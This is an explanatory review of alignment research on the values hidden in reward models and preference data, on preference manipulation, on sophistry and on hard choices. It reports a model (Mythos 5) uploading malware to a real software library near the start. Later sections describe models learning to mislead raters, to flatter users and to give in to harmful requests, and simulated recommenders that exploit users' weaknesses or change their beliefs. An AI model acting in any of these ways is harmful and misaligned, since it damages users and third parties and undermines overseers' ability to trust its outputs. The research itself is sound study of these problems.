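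Inspecting the principles also doesn't show whether the finished model follows them. OpenAI has released test scenarios to check whether its models interpret the Spec as intended, and says the models don't yet fully reflect it. Anthropic admits something similar about Claude. The Harvard Gazette reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 model uploaded malware to a real public software library, arguably breaking one of the constitution's firmest rules, after wrongly concluding that it was working in a simulated internet. A clearer rule might not have prevented this, because the model's mistake was about its environment, which a list of values doesn't describe.

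## Recovering the values a training signal contains

Anyone can read a written principle, but a reward model only returns a number. Its developers know which labels they trained it on, but not necessarily what it rewards. They can, however, give it any answer they like and see the score, whereas Ana's robot could only watch what she ate. Inverse reward design used a written reward to estimate what its designer wanted. The methods in this section identify what a reward scores highly in practice, whether or not anyone wanted it.

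An unintended value can come from the designers' choices, from the raters' habits, or from the pretrained model. The remedy depends on the source. For example, collecting more labels from the same raters won't remove a habit they all share.

### Tracing the goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a search that began with the word "goblin", which ChatGPT used 175% more after the company launched GPT-5.1. Staff later found that the word was concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, which instructed the model to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. This setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin", or about 78 times as many per response as the other settings combined.

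OpenAI then compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs that mentioned the creatures higher. The company had applied this reward only when the Nerdy setting was on, but mentions of goblins also became more common when it was off. Some of the model's outputs had gone back into its training data, which probably helped the mentions spread.

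The comparison identified the reward responsible, but OpenAI doesn't explain why a reward for nerdiness favoured goblins. This search was also easier than most, because users and staff had already noticed something strange.

### Scoring every possible word

One way to find a value that nobody has noticed is to test every possible answer to a question. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this for one-token answers in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. A token is a word or fragment of text that a language model handles as a single unit. The researchers asked ten public reward models "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer. This took about 128,000 scores for each model based on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for each based on Google's Gemma 2. Because the method ranks every token, researchers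 don't need to guess in advance which words matter.

Two reward models from the same developer gave quite different rankings. The one based on Gemma put "love", "wonder" and "hope" near the top, while the one based on Llama put "freedom" first and scored "opportunity" highly. At the bottom, the Llama-based model scored "homosexuals" below "jihadists", and the Gemma-based model put "blacks" close to "killers". Christian and colleagues suspect that minority groups appear unusually often in answers that raters reject, perhaps because many of those answers are hateful. The reward model could then learn to penalise any mention of these groups.

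The prompt's wording and the frequency of each word also affected the rankings. When the researchers asked for the worst thing ever instead of the best, the scores didn't simply reverse, and "depends" scored well for both. For most models, common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. After the researchers controlled for how positive each word was, this frequency effect was still clear in eight of the ten models for the worst thing ever, but in only five for the greatest and two for the best. Raters had no obvious reason to reward common words, so the effect might be left over from pretraining, when the model learned which words people use most.

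As an outside check, they compared the scores with 1.8 million choices from EloEverything, a website where people pick which of two Wikipedia topics they rank higher. They report that the scores agree with these choices, though people who volunteer for such a site may not be typical.

### The same labels on different base models

The developer of the "love" and "freedom" models had trained both on the same preference data. This suggested that the difference came from the *base model*, the language model that a developer turns into a reward model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues investigated this possibility in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), using psychologists' lists of words about agency, such as "success" and "ability", and communion, such as "love" and "friends". They tried 54 versions of the question on ten reward models.

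Llama-based models ranked agency words higher, and communion words lower, than Gemma-based models did. The top ten words of Llama-based models still included more about communion than agency, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33 per model. The averages for Gemma-based models were 5 and 0.

The same split appeared in Llama and Gemma themselves, before anyone had turned them into reward models. To compare the two directly, Christian and colleagues gave each word the score

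½ · (p + q) · (ln q − ln p)

where p is the probability that Gemma answers with that word and q is the probability that Llama does. If Gemma says "freedom" 10% of the time and Llama says it 60% of the time, the score is 0.35 × ln 6, or about 0.63. The first bracket keeps out junk. A scrap of code might be a thousand times likelier under Llama, but if its probability is only one in a billion, its score is practically zero.

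"Freedom" scored highest of more than 85,000 shared tokens, and "Love" scored second lowest, above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes. To check that the score could detect a real change in values, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, including "obedience" and "tradition". Those ten words then received the highest scores.

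The researchers then trained their own reward models, using the same labels and settings for each base model. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed until about a third of the way through training, then stopped narrowing. On a second dataset, reducing the gap substantially took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. A third base model, Alibaba's Qwen, leaned even further towards communion than Gemma, and 100,000 comparisons didn't close its gap with either of the others.

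This is strong evidence that the base model matters, because little else differed between the runs. But the researchers trained only small reward models, and one-word answers are a narrow test. A reward model that scores "freedom" highly might still favour the same advice as other reward models about, say, leaving a job to care for a parent. The 2025 study found similar patterns in somewhat longer answers, but those were strings that a search algorithm had built to get extreme scores, not ordinary advice.

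### What a preference dataset contains

Other researchers look for unintended values in the labels before anyone trains on them. Findeis and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, describe a method that compresses a set of preferences into written principles, the reverse of writing the principles first. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, start from the answers themselves. Their method takes pairs of answers with a label for the preferred one, and works in three steps:

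1. It converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one list from the other. A small network called a sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, using only about four for each pair.
2. A language model looks at five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis". A second model applies this description to 300 new pairs, and the researchers drop the feature if the results don't match.
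3. A regression estimates how each feature affects the chance that raters choose an answer, after allowing for length.

The first two steps don't use the labels, so they show which preferences a dataset could reveal, given the answers that raters like Maya had to choose from. Two of the datasets show how much this depends on the designers. Raters for both had the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's designers took answers from 21 language models, and the answers differed mainly in style and in whether they engaged with the question. Community Alignment's designers prompted one model to write answers with diverse values, and those answers differed more in content.

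The third step shows what raters chose.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in how often it wins |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena, public votes on chatbots | headings, lists and bold text | +19 points |
| LMArena | refuses the request | −31 points |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 points |
| Reddit votes | anecdotes or encouragement in place of guidance | +10 points |
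| Community Alignment | emphasises sustainability | −34 points |

Across seven datasets, the features achieved about two thirds of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. Some raters had also written their reasons, which the method never saw. In 60.4% of these cases, the reason matched at least one feature the method had found in that pair, compared with 33.3% for features picked at random from the rest.

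LMArena voters often preferred answers that complied with harmful requests over answers that refused. In the most direct check of how these votes affected a reward model, Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on 1,000 such pairs and retrained the model. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and its other abilities barely changed. So these labels were at least partly responsible for the original model's poor score.

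### Changing one feature at a time

A reward model may also exaggerate the preferences raters showed. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested this for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote answers to add more of it, then rewrote them again to remove it. Because both versions were rewritten, any general effect of rewriting should cancel out. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the reward models' scores.

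The models' choices differed from the majority's in 39.4% of cases overall. For lists, they differed only about 15% of the time, and when only one answer had a list, raters in the training data had picked it 65.5% of the time. The models' preference for lists could easily have come from those raters. For jargon, the models' choices differed from the new judges' on more than half of the pairs, although raters in the training data had picked the answer with jargon only 54.4% of the time. Training may have turned a slight preference into a strong one, or the base models may have contributed.

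Language models used directly as judges had a similar problem, choosing the more flattering version roughly 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. If developers replace human raters with an AI judge and a list of principles, the judge could therefore add a bias toward flattery that isn't in the principles.

Newer and stronger reward models have these biases too. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined five high-quality ones and found problems with length, flattery and overconfidence. Scores also depended on the order of the answers and on whether an answer was in the style of a particular model. A simple adjustment inside the network reduced some of these biases but not others.

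Bharadwaj and colleagues chose their five features in advance, so they could have missed others. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generates possible explanations for a reward model's scores and keeps those that pass a similar test with altered answers. From only 50 pairs, it identified six suspect patterns, including padding and prestigious-sounding language. Training against these patterns made three reward models more robust on tests of such biases and left their general ability largely intact.

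### Watching the values appear during training

Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, examine a chatbot while it learns from a reward. Their method, Obj-Disco, needs the reward and a series of *checkpoints*, which are copies of the chatbot saved during training. It assumes that a few objectives in plain language can roughly reproduce the reward:

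reward ≈ w₁ · objective₁ + w₂ · objective₂ + …

An AI judge scores each answer on each objective, and the weights w show how much each one counts. The method combines the objectives with a simple function, such as this weighted sum, and builds the list one objective at a time:

1. It finds questions on which the current list predicts the reward badly.
2. It shows a language model how the chatbot's answers to these questions changed from checkpoint to checkpoint, and asks for a description of the trend.
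3. It picks the description that most reduces the prediction error.
4. It keeps this description only if several AI judges can apply it consistently and the chatbot's score on it follows a smooth trend over training.

Suppose the list contains only "gives clear practical advice", and the largest errors are on questions about shoplifting. The chatbot might go from refusing these questions at early checkpoints to giving detailed tips at later ones, which would suggest an objective that the first description doesn't cover.

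Obj-Disco gave a similar result for a public reward model meant to encourage helpfulness. In one run, it gave a weight of 0.35 to specific, clear advice, 0.27 to longer answers, and 0.08 to being more permissive about illegal or unethical acts. In 58.8% of 34 runs, it found an objective that an AI judge considered misaligned. Asking a language model to list the objectives in one go never found one, and checking 15 objectives written in advance found one 44.1% of the time. An auditor who ran Obj-Disco once would therefore have about a 41% chance of missing the problem. Three independent runs would catch it about 93% of the time, but would also make a false alarm more likely.

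To test whether the recovered objectives are real, Chen and colleagues train a second chatbot on them and calculate

(original reward earned by the second chatbot) / (original reward earned by the first)

Obj-Disco consistently exceeded 90%, both with public reward models and with rewards the researchers built from three known objectives. The test is demanding because a description that merely correlated with the reward might not reproduce it in training. But the ratio doesn't subtract what the chatbot would have earned without training. If an untrained chatbot earned 8 and the first trained one earned 10, objectives that changed nothing would still score 80%.

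The evidence from people is weaker. Participants saw an answer from the original chatbot and picked the most similar of four other answers. They picked the one from the chatbot trained on Obj-Disco's objectives 35.6% of the time and the one from the untrained chatbot 20.6% of the time. Guessing would give 25%. In another study, participants tried to identify an objective from examples of changing answers. They were right 39.9% of the time with Obj-Disco's examples and 25.5% with random ones. Participants usually failed to recognise the objectives in the chatbot's behaviour, although the objectives are written in plain language.

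### Telling the sources apart

To find out where a value came from, researchers have to change one possible source and keep the others fixed.

| Suspected source | What to change | What to keep the same | Closest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| designers' choices | a reward, an instruction or the way of producing answers | raters and base model | OpenAI compared how a reward scored outputs with and without goblins |
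| raters' habits | the raters or their labels | answers and base model | Movva and colleagues reversed labels on harmful requests |
| pretrained model | the base model | labels and training settings | Christian and colleagues trained Llama and Gemma on the same labels |

Scoring every word doesn't on its own show where the values behind the scores came from. The low score for "homosexuals" might come from designers who asked for harmless answers, from raters who rejected hateful ones, or from associations in the base model. That score appeared in a Llama-based model, but the Gemma-based one also gave low scores to words for minorities. A quirk of one base model is therefore a less likely cause, though both may have learned from similar internet text.

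Obj-Disco's checkpoints help separate behaviour a chatbot already had from behaviour the reward reinforced. In a small comparison, the full version found the misaligned behaviour in three of four runs, while a version given only the first and last checkpoints found it in one. But Obj-Disco takes the reward as given, so it can't show whether the permissiveness about illegal acts came from raters or from the base model underlying the reward model.

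A preference found in a dataset's labels can't have come from the reward model's base model, because the labels exist before anyone trains a reward model. But analysing the dataset doesn't fully separate the raters' influence from the designers'. LMArena's voters disliked refusals, for example, but its designers chose to let the public ask their own questions and vote on the answers. When a dataset identifies its raters, researchers can at least check whether they share a preference. In Community Alignment, lists were popular overall, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of raters preferred paragraphs.

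The sources also interact, so it may make no sense to say that 30% of a value came from pretraining. The base model had less influence when Christian and colleagues used more labels. A developer who stops at 20,000 comparisons to save money is, in effect, increasing the base model's influence.

### A description can fit without being the cause

Raters in Community Alignment chose answers that emphasised sustainability far less often. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the request. For example, someone who asks for a cheap birthday present may not want a paragraph about recycled packaging. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation, because 75% of the raters described themselves as being in the political centre or on the left.

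"Emphasises sustainability" therefore predicts the raters' choices but may not explain them. A reward model trained on these labels could learn to penalise sustainability advice even when it is relevant, such as when a user asks how to insulate a house. So researchers need to establish both what caused the raters' choices and what causes the reward model's scores. They could investigate both by adding the same sustainability advice to answers where it is relevant, then asking new raters to judge the answers and scoring them with the reward model.

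Even rewritten answers can mislead, because it is hard to change only one feature at a time. In an example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, a plain nine-word sentence about exercise becomes a 15-word sentence full of jargon. A model that scores the jargon version higher might be responding partly to its length.

### Which recovered values are faults

After finding the goblins, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured them and filtered creature words out of its training data. Its search had also turned up other creatures, and someone had to decide which uses were legitimate. OpenAI classed raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but considered most uses of "frog" legitimate.

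Most people would accept that decision, but others are harder. *RewardExplainer* lists uncertainty expressed in numbers as a potential fault. A made-up "73% likely" is a fault, but a patient may be better off hearing that an operation works seven times in ten than that it usually works. The gap between Llama and Gemma shows that at least one of them departs from any single standard, but we can't tell which, because nobody knows where "freedom" should rank compared with "love".

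Bharadwaj and colleagues use a natural standard, agreement with people. By that standard, a strong preference for lists is hardly a fault, although it doesn't suit the 18% who prefer paragraphs. Movva and colleagues depart from it when they reverse LMArena's votes because they judge the voters' preference to be unsafe. Few people would object to reversing a vote if the request was for help with a violent crime, but some might object if an adult had asked for a sexual story. Voters favoured both kinds of content, and the researchers flagged both as potentially unsafe.

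LMArena's votes also determine a public ranking of chatbots. When the researchers recalculated the ranking with the reversed labels, the scores of 16 of the 30 chatbots changed by at least 50 points. If two chatbots are 50 points apart, the higher-ranked one is expected to win 57% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

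## Where human judgement stops being a reliable target

Developers usually test a reward model by checking how well its scores match people's judgements. This standard would have problems even if designers published every choice they made. People's behaviour reflects their weaknesses as well as their values. Their preferences change, and an AI system can change them. And when people can't check a piece of work, they may approve of it for the wrong reasons.

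### Videos people finish and videos they enjoy

Gorman and Armstrong simulated a system that recommends one video a day. It chooses from 1,000 videos, and its goal is for the user to watch the chosen one to the end. Five numbers between 0 and 1 describe what each video offers, such as its genre, story and characters. Five more describe its tricks, such as cliff-hangers. Each user has five matching numbers for what they enjoy and five for the tricks that work on them. The probability that the user finishes the video is

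exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

where Δ_R is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and Δ_p is the distance between the video's tricks and the user's weaknesses.

Only the preferences affect how much the user gains. Gorman and Armstrong set the value of watching a video at 10 − 100Δ_R² and the value of doing something else at 0, so a video is worth watching only if Δ_R² is below 0.1.

Suppose a documentary has a Δ_R² of 0.05 and a Δ_p² of 0.70. The user has a 47% chance of finishing it and gains 5 from watching. A video about celebrity feuds has 0.13 for both, so the user has a 77% chance of finishing it but loses 3. A system that wants completed views will recommend the feuds. The averages for 150 simulated users show the same conflict:

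| System | Videos finished | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| knows preferences and weaknesses, and maximises completed views | about 77% | about −2.4 |
| always picks the video that best fits the user's preferences | about 46% | about +3 |

Other systems started with less knowledge and learned from what the user watched. One that started with knowledge of the user's preferences did the least harm at first, but its choices got worse for the user as it learned which tricks worked. One that started with knowledge of the user's weaknesses made better choices for the user as it learned the preferences. Both moved towards the behaviour of the system that had full knowledge from the start. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is more dangerous for an AI to know people's weaknesses than their values. In the long run, though, the objective seems to matter more than the starting knowledge, because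 every system that pursued completed views left its users worse off.

The size of the harm depends on a value scale that Gorman and Armstrong chose. If they had used 30 instead of 10, the documentary would be worth 25 and the feuds 17. Users who skip a video get 0, so the feuds would be worth 0.77 × 17 ≈ 13.1 on average and the documentary 0.47 × 25 ≈ 11.8. Maximising completed views would then have led to the better choice for the user. The simulation shows how the conflict can arise, but not how bad it is on real sites. Gorman and Armstrong also cite an experiment with real users, some of whom clicked more because they couldn't find what they were looking for. A system that maximised clicks would have made their search harder.

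Preferences and weaknesses enter the formula in the same way, so the record of finished videos would look the same if somebody swapped the labels. The aligned system did better only because its designers told it which five numbers were preferences. On a real site, designers would have to decide whether a taste for cliff-hangers is a weakness or part of enjoying a story.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time, attention and memory. Habits, for instance, save the effort of planning. A system that assumed this would give more weight to choices people made after longer thought, so a film someone picked after reading reviews would count for more than a clip they clicked on without thinking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this may avoid the ambiguity that a preference for simple explanations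 cannot resolve. The assumption is still normative, however, and it can fail when longer thought leads to a worse choice, as when someone knows at once that they want to apologise to a friend but talks themselves out of it after an hour's thought.

### Preferences that a system can change

Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) use this example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* to ask which instruction the assistant should follow. The question is harder if the assistant helped to change her mind. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries pleases her more than encouraging her to eat well. She could end up truly satisfied, even though her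 earlier self would be horrified.

Carroll and colleagues replace the usual fixed reward function with a family of reward functions, R_θ(s, a, s′), one for each state of mind θ, which includes the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each function scores the move from situation s to situation s′ by action a. An action can change θ as well as the situation, so a person may score the same move differently before and after the action.

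Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially scores the theories at −100, but seeing them turns him into a believer, who scores them at +100. If the system stops showing them, he returns to his original views. Suppose the system adds up the scores Bob gives at each step, and doing nothing scores 0. If it shows him theories at every step, it loses 100 at the first step and gains 100 at each later one, so its total is positive from the third step onwards. Over ten steps, the total is −100 + 9 × 100 = 800.

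Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases in which one irreversible action changes the person. A system that adds up scores in this way and plans far enough ahead will change the person if it can please the new version more, on average, than the old one.

Bob originally never wants to see the theories, but once he believes them he always does, so no policy is best for both versions of him. Somebody has to decide which version's scores count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding.

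| Objective | Whose scores count | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | the person at each step | rewards turning people into someone easier to please |
| Final reward | the person at the end | ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | the person at the start | can stop people changing their minds |
| Natural shifts | the person as they would have developed without the system | gives up on helping them develop further |
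| Constrained real-time reward | the person at each step, but the system must not alter how they develop | often permits only doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | the person now, looking one step ahead | misses later harm and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | one version that the designers consider right | the designers have to pick it |
| ParetoUD | every version the person could become, none of whom may lose out | often permits only doing nothing |

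A recommender that maximises clicks uses something like the table's real-time reward. Standard chatbot training is close to final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading it, by which time it may have flattered or misled them. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition gives special authority to an improved version of people's values, so Carroll and colleagues class it as a privileged reward.

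A system that optimises initial reward can't raise its score by changing the standard. But if Bob already believes the theories at the start, the system will keep showing them to him and draw him back if he begins to doubt. Optimising initial reward can also push people away from their original preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. An assistant that served his original ambition would keep encouraging him to write even after he came to score every step at −10.

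Neither a short nor a long planning horizon prevents every kind of harmful influence. Planning only one step ahead would protect Bob, because the first video reduces the system's reward by 100. But a system that plans this way would also serve clickbait, which pleases people now and damages their trust later. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid clickbait.

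ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, allows a policy only if

expected reward under R_θ ≥ expected reward under R_θ from doing nothing

for every state of mind θ that the person could reach. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that nobody could improve for one version of the person without making it worse for another. This rule protects Bob, because his original self objects to the videos. But the same numbers could describe a woman who hates running until a coach gets her to start and then loves it. The rule would stop the coach too. So the scores alone can't distinguish manipulation from good teaching, and somebody has to judge which changes are legitimate.

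Carroll and colleagues found that each of the eight objectives either risks harmful influence or can be too cautious to help. Their examples are deliberately simple, so they show that these failures are possible but not that they are common. The researchers also assume that the system has a way of doing nothing, which is hard to define for a news feed that has to show something. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people often help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences should count.

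### Approval without correctness

An AI system can win undeserved approval without changing anyone's values. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. A rater approves all the right answers but spots only half of the 40 wrong ones, and so approves 80 answers in total. After training on these verdicts, the chatbot gets only 58 right, but it argues so well that the rater spots just 12 of the 42 wrong answers. The rater now approves 88 answers, although the chatbot has become less accurate.

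Wen and colleagues' 2024 work on "unintended sophistry" found a similar pattern in a real system. According to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), training on human feedback raised the model's score from human evaluators by 9.4 points, while its true score fell by 1.8. *The Policy Cliff* attributes the difference to the model learning to exploit biases in how people judge answers.

One such bias is a liking for agreement. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes an analysis of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, in which raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. Training on such preferences sometimes led models to agree with users at the expense of truth. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had become too flattering to be reliable. In tests the paper mentions, models went along with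 illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time, though this maximum doesn't show how often it happens in ordinary use. In other tests it mentions, models supported whichever side of a moral conflict gave them its account. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but people also give them more work that is hard to check.

Developers could use an AI judge that writes out its reasons, so that a person can check those instead of the whole answer. *R-Align* (2026) measured how often such judges reached the right verdict for unsound reasons. Across three benchmarks, the rate ranged from 36.7% to 62.4% for a judge called RRM-32B and from 20.1% to 40.0% for another, Qwen3-14B. A chatbot trained by such a judge could learn to produce whatever misleading cues the judge relies on. *R-Align* proposes assessing a judge's reasons as well as its verdicts, which would catch some problems that an accuracy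 score misses. But the researchers used another model, Gemini 3 Pro, to decide which reasons were sound, so their figures depend on its judgement.

Debate is another way to help a human judge. Two AI systems argue opposite sides, and each tries to expose the other's mistakes. Suppose they disagree about the total of a ledger with 1,024 entries. Both systems give a total for each half, and the judge picks a half where their totals differ. After ten rounds of this, only one entry remains, and the judge can check it without adding up the rest.

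Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a theoretical result that debate can solve any problem in PSPACE, the very large class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The result assumes that both sides argue perfectly, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that finding perfect play is impractical for most games. Debate may also help less with values than with ledgers, because two systems that disagree about whether a frank answer was unkind may never narrow their dispute to a single fact that the judge can check.

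Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest formal methods for checking long chains of moral reasoning. A program can record which arguments defeat which others, then work out which ones a person could accept together. This could expose a contradiction that a tired reader would miss. People would still have to supply the starting judgements and accept the program's rules. The program might also find several defensible sets of conclusions.

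### When neither option is better

Checking can't reveal the right ranking if there isn't one. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that there often isn't one in what she calls *hard choices*, where one option is better in some respects, the other is better in different respects, and neither seems at least as good as the other overall.

In *Hard Choices*, Chang (2017) illustrates this with a choice between apple pie and lemon sorbet, where all that matters is which tastes better to you now. You taste both and decide neither is better. If they were equally good, adding whipped cream to the pie would make it better than the sorbet. But you might taste the improved pie and still think neither is better.

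No reward function can represent these judgements with a single number for each dessert. If neither the pie nor the sorbet is better, their rewards have to be equal:

r(pie) = r(sorbet)

The cream improves the pie, so

r(pie with cream) > r(pie) = r(sorbet)

But you don't think the pie with cream is better than the sorbet. Chang concludes that the two desserts are *on a par*, meaning that people can compare them even though neither is better and they aren't equally good. She cites experimental evidence that people do make such judgements.

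A sceptic might say that you haven't worked out which dessert you prefer. Chang replies that you are the authority on what tastes good to you now, and that if the cream makes too small a difference to notice, you can add more. Other philosophers think "better" is vague in such cases. She answers that people may settle a vague question arbitrarily, but shouldn't settle a hard choice by tossing a coin. This reply is more convincing for careers than for desserts, where most people would happily toss a coin. That difference may come from the stakes rather than from how the options compare.

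In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, Chang says that ethics, law and economics all wrongly assume that one option must be better than, worse than or equal to another. The Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes her alternative for AI, which allows two differently qualified job candidates to be on a par. In *Human in the Loop!*, she proposes building machines that recognise hard choices and then bring in a person. Eckersley's uncertain objectives could also leave a comparison open, but he listed choosing at random as one possible response. Chang's view rules that out unless there is an outside reason for it, such as saving time.

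Chang thinks the person's answer matters because it can affect what they value afterwards. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* gives her example of a woman who could share a life with Tom, Dick or Harry. Committing to Harry makes him the best partner for her, whereas he stays on a par with the others if she only drifts into a relationship with him. If Chang is right, a dating app could not correctly rank Harry first before the woman commits to him, because only her commitment can make him the best partner for her.

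In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) argues that agents built to optimise several objectives can't identify such cases. They can list the options that no other option beats on every count, but choosing between options on that list is often easy. For example, if one job pays twice as much as another but has a commute one minute longer, neither beats the other on every count, yet few people would hesitate. Wang also argues that asking a person isn't enough in many settings. An assistant that sorts thousands of messages a day couldn't stop for every difficult one, so somebody would have to decide which choices deserve a person's time.

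Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a system can leave some options unranked without being exploited through trades that leave it worse off, as long as it never accepts an option worse than one it has already given up. Without this rule, a system with no preference between sorbet and either kind of pie could swap pie with cream for sorbet, and then the sorbet for plain pie, which it likes less than the pie with cream. The rule would make it refuse the plain pie.

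Leaving some options unranked might reduce an AI's incentive to influence people. Suppose an assistant can earn 9 points for a translation but 5 for a tax return. If it adds up points across tasks, it gains by persuading the user to ask for a translation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the assistant rank ways of doing each task but have no preference between sequences of different tasks. It would then try to do the tax return well without steering the user away from it. They admit that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale.

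### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept treating people's preferences as their values in narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people are usually willing to trade price against quality. They reject doing so for general assistants that help someone over many years.

Their main reason is that a preference only ranks options, without recording why. They describe people as first judging options by separate values, then weighing those values against each other where they can, and only then deciding. Someone might have to choose between a democratic country where they risk poverty and a secure one with no political freedom. If that person stays in the democratic country, a system that learns only the choice can't infer whether they value freedom, fear moving or couldn't decide, or how they would choose if the poverty became worse.

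Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose aligning each AI system with the standards of its social role, such as those of a good assistant. The people each system affects would negotiate these standards. This could help with both Bob and the video recommender. People already expect a doctor not to get patients addicted to a drug, even if the patients would later ask for more. A similar standard could forbid a recommender from exploiting users' weaknesses or turning them into believers, whatever they came to prefer. The standards for a running coach could permit encouraging a reluctant beginner, which ParetoUD would not allow.

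One objection is that somebody has to choose these standards too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise this question, and favour agreements that everyone affected could accept over adding up everyone's preferences. Agreement may be easier to reach for one role than for human values as a whole. People with different religions can agree that a tax assistant mustn't invent deductions. But an AI tutor might have to satisfy parents who want drills, pupils who want answers and teachers who want neither. Before they could negotiate, someone would have to decide who takes part and what happens if they can't agree.

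Existing roles can also have bad standards. Doctors once commonly hid fatal diagnoses from their patients, and many considered this part of being a good doctor. A system aligned with that role would have hidden them too, unless its designers had decided the profession was wrong.

Even with a good standard, someone has to judge whether the system meets it. Parents, pupils and teachers might agree that a tutor should explain things correctly, and still give full marks to a clear but false explanation.
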